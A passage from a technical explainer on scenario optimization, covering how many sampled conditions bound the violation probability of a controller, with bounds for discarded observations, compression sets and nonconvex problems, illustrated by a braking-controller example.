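1. Solve the program with only d observations, and let F(α) be the probability that its solution has a violation probability of at most α. F is unknown for now.
2. Take m observations, with m ≥ d. Exactly one set of d positions contains the support constraints, and by symmetry all C(m,d) sets are equally likely. Each therefore has probability 1/C(m,d).
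3. The first d positions contain the support constraints exactly when the solution built from them satisfies the other m − d observations. If that solution has violation probability α, this happens with probability (1 − α)^(m−d). Averaging over α gives ∫ (1 − α)^(m−d) dF(α) = 1/C(m,d).
4. This equation holds for every m ≥ d, so it fixes the average of every power of 1 − α. Only one distribution between 0 and 1 has these averages, and it is F(α) = α^d.
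5. Now set m = N and include only solutions with α > ε. Adding up over the C(N,d) sets gives C(N,d) ∫ (1 − α)^(N−d) d α^(d−1) dα, with α running from ε to 1. Repeated integration by parts turns this into the binomial sum.

The fourth step accounts for the improvement over the 2006 result. As with the tyre interval, the subset bound overstates the chance that a bad solution passes the remaining observations. Solutions built from ten observations almost always have a high violation probability. Since F(α) = α^10, half of them have one above 93%, and only about one in ten trillion has one below 5%. The integral uses each solution's actual chance of passing. The events for different subsets also don't overlap, because only one subset can contain the support constraints, so adding their probabilities does not overstate the total.

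F doesn't depend on the problem or on the distribution of the conditions, and neither did the probability mass below a frozen controller's smallest margin. Here V has the distribution of the d-th smallest of N independent uniform numbers. Its mean is exactly d/(N + 1), so the 2005 limit on the average can't be improved for fully supported programs. *On the expected probability of constraint violation in sampled convex programs* (2009) gives an exact expression for this mean in sampled convex programs. In the running case the mean is 1.0%, about a third of the 3.2% that the engineers can claim with near-certainty.

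If a program has fewer than d support constraints, Campi and Garatti grow a ball around the solution until it touches enough constraints to bring the number up to d. Any constraint that the solution violates also cuts into the ball, so the ball's violation probability is at least V. The five steps, with small changes, then apply to the ball and give an upper bound on V. In some degenerate problems, such as those where several constraints coincide, even the ball has too few support constraints. For these, Campi and Garatti shift every constraint by a small random amount, apply the result to the shifted problem and let the shifts shrink to zero.

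### Samples without a solution

The 2008 theorem assumes that some decision satisfies all the sampled constraints. This always holds when the engineers maximize γ, since they can satisfy any finite number of constraints by lowering γ far enough. But if they fix the required margin in advance and minimize, say, the force on the brakes, there may be samples for which no controller satisfies every constraint.

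*Random Convex Programs* (Calafiore, 2010) extends the theorem to programs that may be infeasible. An infeasible program, in which no decision satisfies all the constraints, can have d + 1 support constraints. In the plane, for instance, three half-planes may have no common point even though any two of them do, so removing any one makes the program feasible. Calafiore replaces d with *Helly's dimension*, the largest number of support constraints that occurs with positive probability. It is at most d if every sample gives a feasible program and at most d + 1 otherwise. In the second case, the binomial sum has one more term, and the result for ten variables and a thousand observations rises from 3.2% to 3.4%.

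He also corrected the 2008 paper's remark that the original sum would still bound the probability that a solution exists and has V > ε. In his counterexample, there is one variable x to minimize, and each observation imposes one of two equally likely constraints, x ≥ 1 or −2 ≤ x ≤ −1. Two observations conflict with probability one half, in which case no solution exists. Otherwise they are identical, and a new observation violates the solution with probability one half. So the probability that a solution exists and has V > 0.49 is 0.5. The original sum with d = 1 gives only 0.51², or about 0.26, while the sum with an additional term gives 0.76.

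When there are too few support constraints, Calafiore's proof gives every observation a random label and adds those with the highest labels until it reaches the required number, instead of using a ball. The proof assumes nondegeneracy, meaning that with probability one the support constraints alone reproduce the solution. This assumption fails if the same observation can occur twice, because removing one copy of a decisive observation leaves the other in force, so neither copy is a support constraint. A log that rounds friction and speed to a few values could easily contain such copies. Calafiore notes that small perturbations make the assumption unnecessary in many cases, for example when the allowed decisions form a region with nonzero volume for every sample.

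### A noise compensator with two gains

Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, apply the theorem to a compensator that cancels measured noise in a system with four uncertain coefficients. The compensator has two gains. The authors minimize a number h subject to the constraint that the variance of the output is at most h in every sampled system. This is the program that maximizes γ with the signs reversed, and h is the third variable. They choose ε = 1% and β = 10^-10, and use an explicit sample size derived from the binomial sum:

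N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

For d = 3 this gives 5,206 observations. Solving the binomial sum numerically would have reduced the number to about 2,900.

The optimal h is 1.16, so the variance exceeds 1.16 in at most 1% of the possible systems. If the nominal coefficients are correct, a compensator tuned to them removes the noise completely and outperforms the robust one, but its variance rises above 1.16 for other systems in the uncertainty set. The authors sampled uniformly from a range of two underlying parameters, so the 1% is a share of that range and not necessarily a failure rate in practice.

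### What convexity and the number of variables rule out

The theorem places very few restrictions on the conditions. Calafiore and Campi stress that their approach covers all convex constraints, even families with infinite VC dimension, for which the classical theory gives no bound. But the margin has to be concave in the decision's parameters, and for most learned algorithms it isn't. For example, averaging the weights of two good neural network controllers can produce a bad one. Without convexity, there can be more than d support constraints. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi, in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, illustrate this with a problem in which removing any of the six constraints changes the solution.

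Engineers can sometimes restore convexity by choosing different parameters. To design a feedback controller for a linear system with random disturbances, Campi and colleagues optimize the coefficients of an auxiliary filter instead of the controller's own, then compute the controller from the filter. The system's output depends linearly on the filter's coefficients, so the sum of the squared outputs is convex in them. This works because they know the system exactly and only the disturbance is uncertain.

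The guarantee also applies only to the optimal solution. Calafiore and Campi contrast this with results based on VC dimension, which hold for every decision that satisfies the sampled constraints. If the engineers stop the solver early or adjust a gain by hand after seeing the result, the resulting decision may depend on more than d observations, and the binomial bound does not cover it.

Even for convex problems, N has to grow in proportion to d. At ε = 1% and β = 10^-6, going from ten variables to eleven takes about 170 more observations. A model with a million parameters would need about 100 million observations, and if d exceeds N, the binomial sum equals 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee. Some margin-based bounds don't depend on d. The theorem also requires enough observations for all d variables, even if the solution turns out to depend on only three observations, because the engineers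 have to fix ε before they see the solution.

Nemirovski, an optimization theorist, calls an earlier form of the result striking because it assumes only convexity, but in *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints* (2012) he also identifies two limitations. First, the required N grows like 1/ε, which is prohibitive for violation levels of 10^-5 or less, and he considers such levels necessary in engineering. With ten variables and β = 10^-6, ε = 10^-5 requires about 3.3 million observations. Second, the method needs samples from the right distribution, which he thinks decision-makers rarely know precisely. Recorded data avoid this problem if future conditions come from the same source.

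The sampled problem can also differ greatly from the fully robust one even when ε is small. Calafiore and Campi construct an example in which one condition in a million requires x to be at least a million, while the others only require x ≥ 0. The smallest x that satisfies every condition is a million, but a program with a thousand observations almost always returns zero. Whether zero is acceptable depends on the consequences of violating the rare condition. *Worst‐Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty* derives an upper bound on the size of the worst violation and relates it to the probability of violation.

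Rare conditions cause the opposite problem when they do appear in the sample. Because the program has to satisfy every observation, one road with black ice in a sample of a thousand can make the optimal γ far lower than what the controller could have achieved on the other 999.

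## Discarding observations, and the link to compression learning (2011–2023)

If one road with black ice lowers the estimated robustness value, the engineers can discard it, retune the controller on the other 999 observations and report the smallest of those 999 margins. The car may still meet black ice, so V has to include it. V is now the probability that a new condition gives a margin below the higher reported value, as the discarded road does.

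The engineers can't treat the remaining observations as if none had been discarded. A frozen controller that collides in 5% of conditions fails on about 50 of the thousand roads, and if the engineers delete those 50, no failures remain among the other 950. The formula for a decision fixed before sampling would then give ε = 1.4%, well below the true 5%. The correct calculation counts the deletions as failures. If r is the number of discarded observations, the probability that V exceeds ε is at most the binomial sum with i running from 0 to r. For r = 10 in a thousand, this gives ε = 3.4%.

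Retuning has a second drawback, because the engineers can choose which observations to drop. Suppose they want the shortest interval that contains a sample of temperatures, but may discard ten of the temperatures. They can drop all ten from the cold end, nine from the cold end and one from the hot end, and so on, which gives 11 candidate intervals. They will pick the shortest, which may be short because the sample happened to contain few temperatures from a range that is common in reality.

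### The 2011 bound

Campi and Garatti (2011), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, put a price on both kinds of freedom. For a convex program with d variables and r discarded observations, they prove that

probability that V > ε ≤ C(r+d−1, r) · Σ C(N,i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to r + d − 1.

The engineers may choose the r observations to discard by any rule, such as searching for the best set or repeatedly discarding the observation whose removal helps most. The theorem assumes that, for every finite set of observations, the program has a unique solution and the allowed decisions form a region with nonempty interior.

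It also assumes that the final decision violates every removed observation. For the braking controller, this means the margin on each discarded road is below the reported value, though the car doesn't necessarily collide there. If the retuned controller does better than the reported value on a discarded road, that road doesn't count as a removal, and the rule has to discard another instead. This may be impossible if observations repeat. If all thousand roads were identical, for example, dropping ten would leave the solution unchanged, so it would still satisfy those ten.

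The proof is again a union bound over subsets, this time the subsets of discarded observations.

1. Fix r positions in the sample before looking at the data, and solve the program with the other N − r observations. The discarded observations are independent of this solution.
2. If the solution has violation probability v, it violates all r discarded observations with probability v^r.
3. The 2008 theorem for convex programs limits how often v is large. Averaging v^r over the values of v above ε, in the worst case that this theorem allows, bounds the probability that the solution has V > ε and also violates all r.
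4. There are C(N,r) possible sets of positions. Multiplying the result of step 3 by this number gives the bound.

Step 2 keeps the factor added by discarding observations small. There are 2.6 × 10^23 ways to discard ten observations from a thousand, but a decision with V = 6.4% violates ten particular ones with a probability of about one in a trillion. These effects partly cancel, leaving a factor of C(r+d−1, r). In a fully supported program, this is exactly the number of solutions that violate r observations. It equals 11 for the interval with ten discards (d = 2) and 1 for a frozen controller, where only γ is free.

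In the running case, with N = 1000, d = 10 and β = 10^-6, discarding only the black-ice road raises ε from 3.2% to 3.7%. Discarding ten observations raises it to 6.4%, and the factor in the bound is then 92,378. Campi and Garatti show that for the worst problem and removal rule, the probability is at least the binomial sum without the factor. With ten discards that sum gives 4.8%, so no bound that covers every removal rule can be lower.

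### What discarding buys

In one example, Campi and Garatti fit a strip of constant vertical width around a cubic curve to contain 2000 data points. The program has five variables, which are the cubic's four coefficients and the strip's width. They then remove points in steps of ten, using β = 10^-10 each time.

| Points removed | Strip width | Violation level ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.08 | 1.7% |
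| 10 | 4.32 | 3.1% |
| 50 | 2.84 | 6.8% |
| 90 | 2.06 | 9.7% |

The first ten removals reduce the width by 29%, and later removals generally help less. The user can look at all ten strips, from 0 to 90 removals, before choosing one, because by the union bound the ten guarantees hold together except with probability 10^-9. The last strip leaves out 4.5% of the points, and its guarantee of 9.7% is about twice that observed rate. For a fixed ε, the share of observations that users may discard approaches ε as N grows.

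Discarding observations also avoids excessive caution. Suppose the aim is to find the smallest number that exceeds a random quantity with probability at least 80%, so a violation probability of up to 20% is acceptable. Using the largest of 15 draws gives a 3.5% chance that the violation probability exceeds 20%. Discarding the 93 largest of 552 draws and using the largest that remains gives the same chance. But the average violation probability is 6% in the first case and 17% in the second, which is much closer to the permitted 20%, so the second number is typically lower.

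To get close to the best possible decision in general, the user has to discard the r observations whose removal improves the objective most. Campi and Garatti prove that with enough data, the resulting decision performs at least as well as the best decision for a slightly stricter violation level. Finding that set of observations can take an impractical amount of computation, but the bound on V holds even if the user doesn't find it.

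### Scenario programs as compression schemes

The 2008 and 2011 bounds came from optimization theory. In *On the connection between compression learning and scenario based single-stage and cascading optimization problems* (2015), Margellos, Prandini and Lygeros showed that results of this kind also follow from Littlestone and Warmuth's 1986 argument. A convex scenario program is a compression scheme whose first rule selects d observations that determine the solution and whose second rule solves the program again with only those d.

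The original subset bound therefore applies without assuming nondegeneracy. If a log contains two copies of a decisive road, neither is a support constraint, but a set of d observations that includes either copy still reproduces the solution. The union bound only requires that at least one such set exists.

Margellos and colleagues prove that if, with probability one, exactly one such set exists, the binomial sum of 2008 gives the exact probability that V exceeds ε. In the running case, uniqueness lowers ε from 6.6% to 3.2%. The same bounds hold for any procedure that guarantees d observations are enough. Convexity is one way to guarantee this, but the proof doesn't require it. They apply the method to cascading problems, in which the solution of one program enters the next.

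They also extend the subset bound to decisions that violate r observations. Fix d positions and build the decision from them. If its V exceeds ε, it violates at most r of the other N − d observations with a probability no greater than the corresponding binomial sum. A union bound over the possible positions gives

C(N,d) · Σ C(N−d,i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−d−i), summed over i from 0 to r.

Here the union is over the observations that determine the decision instead of those discarded. The theorem assumes that the decision violates the discarded observations, but Berger points out that the proof never uses this assumption. With ten discards, the running case gives 9.5%. The 1986 formula for decisions with failures gives 11.7% for the same d and r, because it counts the sets of possible failures without accounting for how unlikely the failures are.

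### Removing observations in stages

A stricter removal rule can eliminate the factor C(r+d−1, r). Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2023), in *On the Exact Feasibility of Convex Scenario Programs With Discarded Constraints*, solve the program with all observations, remove the d support constraints, solve it again, and repeat until they have removed r observations. If a stage has fewer than d support constraints, they make up the number with other observations, taken in an order fixed in advance. The resulting bound is

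probability that V > ε ≤ Σ C(N,i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to r + d − 1.

This is the 2008 formula with r + d in place of d. Running the procedure on only the r removed observations and the d that determine the final solution gives the same solution at every stage. Romao and colleagues prove that no other set of r + d observations has this property, so the 2015 result for unique compression sets applies. With ten discards, the running case gives 4.8%.

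For the temperature interval, the rule removes the coldest and the hottest observation at each stage. Discarding ten observations therefore removes five from each end, which leaves one candidate interval instead of 11. The bound is exact in this example. More generally, it is exact for fully supported programs if every solution that could be built from d of the observations left at a given stage violates each observation removed at that stage. The paper gives no general way to check this condition. The bound itself doesn't require the final decision to violate the removed observations, but it requires nondegeneracy at every stage.

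The 2011 proof can't establish this result because it allows any removal rule. *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification* (2026) explains that a decision may violate all the removed observations even though they don't help reconstruct it. Deleting one of the other observations may also change which ones the rule removes. When the support constraints are removed in stages, the removed observations record the steps that led to the decision.

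The staged rule allows less freedom in choosing what to discard. To remove the black-ice road, the engineers would have to remove ten observations, including some that may hardly affect the result. For the temperatures, the shortest interval might leave out ten hot days and no cold ones, which the rule doesn't allow. Romao and colleagues compare their method with one-at-a-time removal in a production problem with ten variables and 2000 observations. At ε = 8%, their bound permits more removals, and the objective improves by about 4%. At ε = 3% or below there is no improvement, partly because their method can only remove observations in tens. It also needs less computation, taking 11 optimizations to remove 100 observations instead of 1101.

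In a second paper, *Probabilistic feasibility guarantees for convex scenario programs with an arbitrary number of discarded constraints*, Romao, Margellos and Papachristodoulou (2023) cover values of r that are not multiples of d. The size of the compression set is then found by rounding r up to the next multiple of d and adding d. With ten variables, removing 11 observations therefore requires a compression set of 30, the same as removing 20. They conclude that there is usually no reason to choose an r between multiples of d. The 2011 bound is still used where a flexible removal rule is convenient. For example, *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses it to decide how many observations to discard when estimating which states a system can reach.

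### Berger's bound and a comparison

Berger takes the union over the discarded sets, as in 2011, but makes no assumption about whether the decision violates them. Once the r positions are fixed, the other N − r observations are an ordinary sample, and the decision satisfies all of them. He applies his bound for such consistent decisions and multiplies it by the number of possible discarded sets:

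C(N,r) · C(N−r,d) · min (1 − ε)^(N−r−m) / C(m,d), with the minimum over m from d to N − r.

The proof requires stability, meaning that adding an observation that the decision already satisfies doesn't change the decision. The procedure that runs after the discarding must be stable, but the rule that selects the discards can be arbitrary.

The table compares the four bounds for the case Berger plots (N = 500, r = 50, β = 0.05) and for the running case with ten discards. Each entry is the value of ε at which the bound equals β.

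| Bound | Main requirements | N = 500, d = 10 | N = 500, d = 50 | Running case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romao and colleagues | convex program, nondegeneracy at every stage, removal in batches of d | 14.4% | 23.0% | 4.8% |
| Campi and Garatti | convex program, final decision violates every removed observation | 24.0% | 44.3% | 6.4% |
| Margellos and colleagues | d retained observations reproduce the decision | 28.2% | 50.7% | 9.5% |
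| Berger | the same, plus stability | 36.6% | 51.1% | 9.7% |

A decision fixed before sampling that failed on 50 of 500 observations would get a bound of 12.5%. With ten variables, the staged rule adds about two percentage points to this, and free choice under the 2011 bound adds more than eleven. Berger's bound is the weakest in all three cases because it multiplies by the full C(N,r) without the factor v^r that offsets most of it in the 2011 proof. It is better than the 2015 bound when d is well above r. At d = 100, with the other values unchanged, Berger's bound gives 64% and the 2015 bound gives 66%.

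Romao and colleagues prove their bound only for convex programs. Margellos and colleagues show that the 2011 bound extends to any procedure in which exactly one set of d retained observations determines the decision, provided that the decision violates every discarded observation. But Berger notes that engineers can't check this uniqueness without knowing the distribution. For a neural network controller, they would therefore probably use one of the other two bounds. They would first need to show that some known number of observations always determines the controller.

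## Bounds computed after the decision is known (2018–2025)

For a convex program, engineers know before they sample that at most d observations determine the solution. Most learned algorithms come from nonconvex problems, in which removing any observation may change the result. *Robust non-convex optimization with structured constraints* (Gallo, Falsone and colleagues) points out that reproducing a nonconvex solution can take all N observations. So in general, no sample size guarantees a chosen violation level in advance.

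Some nonconvex problems do have a known limit, but it is often too high to use. One example is a program with a linear objective that would be convex if none of its variables had to be whole numbers. With c continuous variables and w whole-number ones, the limit is (c + 1)·2^w − 1 observations. For one continuous and ten whole-number variables, that is already 2,047, twice as many observations as the engineers have.

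### Letting the sample set the claim

In 2018 Campi and colleagues reversed the order of work in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*. The engineers compute the decision first, then look for a compression set, and its size k determines what they claim. Before sampling they only need a list of violation levels ε(0), ε(1), …, ε(N), one for each size they might find. If ε(N) = 1 and

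Σ C(N,k)(1 − ε(k))^(N−k) = β, summed over k from 0 to N − 1,

then the claim V ≤ ε(k) is false with probability at most β. The procedure must be a fixed rule that returns a decision for any number of observations, and the decision must pass all the observations it was built from. The theorem doesn't require convexity, nondegeneracy or even optimization.

The proof applies the 1986 argument to every size at once. Each set of k positions fixed in advance produces a false claim with probability at most (1 − ε(k))^(N−k), and there are C(N,k) such sets. The engineers' search always ends with one of these sets, so a union bound over the sets of every size limits the probability of a false claim to the sum above, which equals β. The set of all N observations adds nothing to the sum, because the bound ε(N) = 1 is always true.

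Each term of the sum is the share of β that the engineers spend on one size. If they give all N sizes the same share, β/N, then

ε(k) = 1 − [β/(N·C(N,k))]^(1/(N−k)).

For N = 1000 and β = 10^-6, this gives a bound of 5.4% at k = 6 and 7.7% at k = 11. In the running case, with ten retained observations, the bound is 7.3%. If the size had been fixed at ten in advance, all of β could be assigned to k = 10, and the bound would be 6.6%, which is 0.7 percentage points lower.

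For decisions that pass every observation, this bound is the 2005 bound of Graepel and colleagues without their simplification. The 2018 paper applied this kind of guarantee to nonconvex design problems, for which control engineers had been looking for a limit d.

### Finding a small compression set

Campi and colleagues suggest a greedy search that goes through the sample one observation at a time. The search removes an observation and runs the procedure again on those that remain. If the decision is exactly the same, it leaves that observation out for good, and otherwise it puts it back. The observations that remain at the end form a compression set.

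For an optimization problem, dropping any member of the resulting set changes the solution, but the sample may contain a smaller compression set. Finding the smallest one may require trying every subset. The engineers don't need the smallest, because the theorem holds for any compression set they find. If the search returns 15 observations when ten would have been enough, they claim 9.3% instead of 7.3%, and the claim is still valid.

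The search takes a lot of computation, because with a thousand observations the engineers have to retrain the braking controller a thousand times. In convex problems they can often identify the compression set from the solution, because the set consists of the constraints that hold with equality there. Gallo and colleagues warn that in nonconvex problems the set may also include constraints that hold with strict inequality.

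The theorem applies to whatever controller the engineers' algorithm returns, even a poor local optimum, provided that the controller passes every observation and the algorithm is a fixed function of the data. The binomial bound for convex programs covers only the exact optimum.

In some problems k is known without a search. Suppose an ecologist catches N insects and lists the species. One insect of each species is enough to reproduce the list, so k is the number of species found. V is the probability that the next insect belongs to a new species. Campi and colleagues simulated such a problem by drawing 1000 numbers from a Poisson distribution with mean 3. They found 11 distinct values and could claim that the next draw is new with probability at most 7.7%. If those values were 0 to 10, the true probability is about 0.03%, so the bound was very loose. If the numbers came from a continuous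 distribution, every draw would be new, so k would equal N and the bound would be 1, as for the controller that memorizes its sample.

### A controller with whole-number inputs

Campi and colleagues tested the theorem on a system with two state variables, which a controller should bring close to zero in eight steps. At each step the input must be a whole number from −5 to 5. The four coefficients that describe how the state evolves are uncertain, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. They drew 1000 such systems and chose the input sequence that minimizes h, the largest final distance from zero of either variable in any sampled system. The minimum was 0.0257. A sequence designed for the average coefficients left the final states too widely scattered.

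With one continuous variable and eight whole-number ones, the known limit is 511 observations. The subset bound for d = 511 gives a violation level of 76%, and even the binomial sum would give about 58%. The greedy search found that three observations were enough, which gives 3.9%. When the experiment was repeated with 100 new samples, the size k was always between 3 and 7, the claimed violation levels ranged from 3.9% to 5.9%, and all the claims were true. The average k rose only from about 4.5 to 5.1 as the sample size N went from 250 to 1000.

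### Why the binomial bound does not carry over

The 7.3% in the running case is more than twice the 3.2% for a convex program with ten variables. Campi and colleagues show with a geometric example that part of this gap is unavoidable for a theorem this general. The example takes N random points on a circle and the tangent line at each. The decision is the point farthest from the centre where two tangents cross, among those crossing points that no other tangent separates from the circle. The two tangents through that point always determine the decision, so k = 2.

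A new tangent cuts this point off exactly when it touches the circle on the arc between the two tangents, so V is that arc's share of the circle. The procedure in effect picks the widest gap between neighbouring points that spans at most half the circle. With ten points, V exceeds 30% in about 37% of samples, whereas the binomial sum for d = 2 would give a bound of only 15%. With 1000 points and β = 10^-6, the exact violation level is 2.1%, between the binomial sum's 1.7% and the fixed-size subset bound's 2.7%.

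The binomial proof fails here because a new tangent constraint that the decision already satisfies can still change the decision. This happens when all the points lie on one half of the circle and the new point falls on the other half. It can't happen when the decision solves an optimization problem. Later bounds that use this property are nearly as sharp as those for convex programs, without needing convexity or nondegeneracy.

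### Sharper bounds under nondegeneracy

Convex programs have the opposite problem, because d is known but may be far larger than necessary. If a program has 100 variables but its solution turns out to have only ten support constraints, the 2008 theorem still gives 15.1% for N = 1000. Campi and Garatti, in *Wait and judge*, showed in 2018 that the engineers may wait for the solution, count its support constraints and use a level close to the one for a program with that many variables. For k support constraints, the level is ε(k) = 1 − t, where t is the solution between 0 and 1 of

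C(N,k) t^(N−k) = β/(N + 1) · Σ C(m,k) t^(m−k), summed over m from k to N.

When ε is well above k/N, the sum is almost exactly 1/ε^(k+1), and the equation becomes

(N + 1) · C(N,k) · ε^(k+1) · (1 − ε)^(N−k) = β.

The even split of the nonconvex theorem has almost the same form, N·C(N,k)(1 − ε)^(N−k) = β, but lacks the factor ε^(k+1). In the running case, the wait-and-judge level is 3.8%, so this factor is about 3 × 10^-16 and offsets most of C(N,k), the number of subsets, which is 2.6 × 10^23. The table gives violation levels for N = 1000 and β = 10^-6.

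| Size k | Nonconvex theorem, even split | Wait-and-judge | Binomial sum with d = k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.9% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| 50 | 20.4% | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 31.7% | 16.1% | 15.1% |

The proof starts from equations like those for fully supported programs. When the number of support constraints varies, the equations no longer determine the distribution of V, but they still limit how often a small k can occur with a high V. Campi and Garatti calculate the worst case that the equations allow.

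Nondegeneracy is a mild assumption for convex programs but a strong one for other problems. Suppose that the best setting of a nonconvex controller lies in a region that observations 17 and 402 both rule out, so the solver returns a worse setting far away. Removing either observation alone doesn't change the solution, because the other still rules out the region, so neither is a support constraint. Keeping only the support constraints makes the region feasible again and changes the solution, which violates nondegeneracy. Campi and colleagues therefore avoided the assumption in their nonconvex theorem.

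Garatti and Campi (2019), in *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization*, extended the wait-and-judge result to limits on both sides of V. Under nondegeneracy, V lies between 1 − t₂ and 1 − t₁ with probability at least 1 − β, where t₁ and t₂ are the smaller and larger solutions of

C(N,k) t^(N−k) = β/(2N) · Σ C(i,k) t^(i−k) + β/(6N) · Σ C(i,k) t^(i−k).

The first sum runs from i = k to N − 1 and the second from N + 1 to 4N. If 1 − t₂ is negative, the lower limit is zero. In the running case, V is between 0 and 3.9%. With 100 support constraints, it is between 5.4% and 16.3%, so the engineers also learn that the decision fails under at least 5% of conditions. With ten times as many observations and support constraints, the range narrows to 8.3–11.9%.

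Two programs with the same number of variables d can have very different distributions of V, so no bound based on d alone can be tight for both. Garatti and Campi show that the pair (k, V) nevertheless stays within the same narrow band for both. They also construct problems with a fully known distribution in which the pair spreads over nearly as wide a band. They conclude that not knowing the distribution widens the band only slightly, compared with knowing that one faces such a problem.

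### No guarantee for a particular k

The parameter β still refers to all the samples the engineers might have drawn. After finding k = 10, they would like to say that at most a share β of the samples with k = 10 lead to a false claim. Garatti and Campi (2023), in *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization*, prove that no useful statement of this kind holds for every distribution.

In their counterexample, the task is to find the lowest point in the plane that lies inside every sampled region. A region is V-shaped with probability 1 − q, and its tip is then at a random place on a horizontal line. It is U-shaped with probability q, and its lowest point is then somewhere below that line. If the sample contains at least two V-shaped regions, the solution lies where two of them cross, and k = 2. So k = 1 only if at most one sampled region is V-shaped. The solution is then either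 the tip of that region or a point below the line. A new V-shaped region excludes it in both cases, so V is at least 1 − q.

For q = 10% and N = 20, every sample with k = 1 gives a decision that fails under at least 90% of conditions, and this share approaches 100% as q approaches zero. But k = 1 has a probability of only 1.8 × 10^-18, so these samples hardly affect the overall rate of false claims. The wait-and-judge theorem bounds only the probability that a small k and a high V occur together, which is low here because k = 1 is so rare. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) notes the same limitation for bounds that combine k with the number of failures on a separate validation set.

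Dividing the joint probability by the probability of observing k gives a conditional guarantee. With the even split, a false claim and a given k occur together with probability at most β/N. If that k occurs with probability p, the claim is false for at most a fraction β/(Np) of the samples with that k. In the whole-number control example, k = 3 occurred in about 5% of runs with N = 1000. If 5% is close to the true probability, the conditional error rate is at most about 2 × 10^-8. For any k that occurs with probability at least one in a thousand, the conditional rate is at most the original β of one in a million.

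The engineers usually don't know p, so Garatti and Campi assume a prior distribution over the possible probabilities of each k. This is a much weaker assumption than a prior over the distributions of the conditions. In one example, a program has ten variables, N = 2500 and k = 10. If all ways of distributing probability among the sizes 0 to 10 are equally plausible beforehand, the conditional probability that V exceeds 1% is at most 0.23%. With 1000 variables and the same kind of prior, k = 10 is a rare event, and the method can guarantee V ≤ 1% with a probability of only 6%. It can guarantee V ≤ 1.5% with a probability of 99.9%.

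One test of the method used a public set of 68,040 images, each described by 25 numerical features. An optimization program with 50 variables computed the smallest box containing the feature values of 500 images. Thirteen of these images lay on the boundary of the box. With a flat prior, this count implied that the probability of a new image falling outside the box was almost certainly below 7%. The calculation was then repeated 10,000 times with other images. In the runs that also had 13 images on the boundary, the share of unused images outside the box agreed with the bound.

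### Procedures that cannot be certified

For some procedures, no number of observations gives a useful guarantee. Berger and Jungers (2025), in *PAC Learnability of Scenario Decision-Making Algorithms*, study which procedures can be certified, meaning that for every ε and β there is a sample size that makes V ≤ ε with probability 1 − β, whatever the distribution. A finite VC dimension or a compression scheme of bounded size is sufficient, but they show that neither is necessary.

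In one of their examples, a rule must name a whole number different from every number in the sample, and it returns 1 plus the sum of the sampled numbers. Changing any sampled number can change the answer, and Berger and Jungers prove that the rule has no compression scheme of bounded size. The rule can still be certified, because each answer fails for only one number and the decisions have VC dimension 1. A bound based on k would not show this, so without further assumptions a large k doesn't mean the decision is unreliable.

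They also give a necessary condition for certification. Suppose that whenever the procedure is given some of the conditions in a set, its decision passes those and fails all the others. If such sets exist in every size, the procedure can't be certified. This is because when a set has 2N equally likely members, a sample of N observations contains at most half of them and the decision fails on the rest, so V is at least 50% for every sample. Such sets exist in every size for the controller that memorizes its observations, and for some ordinary design methods.

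In the practical example, a planner looks for a path from a start to a target. A fixed obstacle lies below the direct route, and a barrier extends at a random angle from the midpoint. A planner that computes the shortest path around all the sampled barriers can't be certified. For instance, if the barriers are spokes of equal length, this path runs in straight lines from tip to tip, and almost any new spoke between two sampled ones blocks it. A second planner looks only for the shortest parabola that avoids the barriers. Any one barrier that the parabola touches is enough to reproduce it, so k = 1, and a thousand sampled barriers give a violation level of 2.1%.

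The necessary condition is not sufficient. Berger and Jungers construct a procedure that satisfies it but, for a suitable distribution, has V = 50% with probability at least one half at every sample size. No condition is known to be both necessary and sufficient.

### Redesigning until the claim is acceptable

When the guarantee depends on k, engineers may find after finishing a design that ε(k) is too high. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) recommends repeating the process with more observations until ε(k) is low enough. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) uses such a loop. It first guesses the number of support constraints. In each round, it draws enough new observations for that number, solves the program and counts the support constraints.

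Suppose the engineers need a bound of 5% but found k = 10 with 1,000 observations, which gives 7.3% under the nonconvex theorem. If k stays at 10, they need about 1,560 observations for a single claim at β = 10^-6. Separate rounds have to share β, which raises the requirement to about 1,580 for two rounds and 1,610 for ten. The extra data and computation are a larger burden than sharing β. If the second round uses only fresh observations, the total is about 2,580, and the greedy search requires another 1,580 training runs.

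The engineers can also keep the old observations and add new ones, if they fix the sample size for each round in advance. The theorem then applies to each round's sample separately, and the union bound holds even though the samples overlap. If they instead draw an entirely new sample each round, they can choose its size after seeing the previous k.

Redrawing samples of the same size until a small k appears is riskier, because it selects the samples for which no conditional guarantee exists. The union bound still covers this practice if the engineers count and report every attempt. A hundred attempts at β = 10^-6 then have a total error probability of at most 10^-4. Collecting more observations may not help either. If k grows in proportion to N, as it does for the memorizing controller, ε(k) never falls to an acceptable level.

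Garatti and Campi (2019), in *Complexity-based modulation of the data-set in scenario optimization*, adjust the amount of data to the complexity they observe. Gallo and colleagues adapt this scheme to nonconvex problems in which the uncertain conditions only shift the limits of q separate requirements. For each requirement, only the observation with the strictest limit matters, so at most q observations determine the solution. Engineers can identify these decisive observations by sorting, without running the optimization. They set sample sizes N₀, N₁, …, N_q in advance and collect observations up to each size in turn, stopping at the first N_j where at most j observations are decisive. If three observations are decisive, they can stop at N₃, which may be far below N_q. They then solve the nonconvex problem once using only the decisive observations. One application is a ventilation system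 whose fan and compressor each have three settings.

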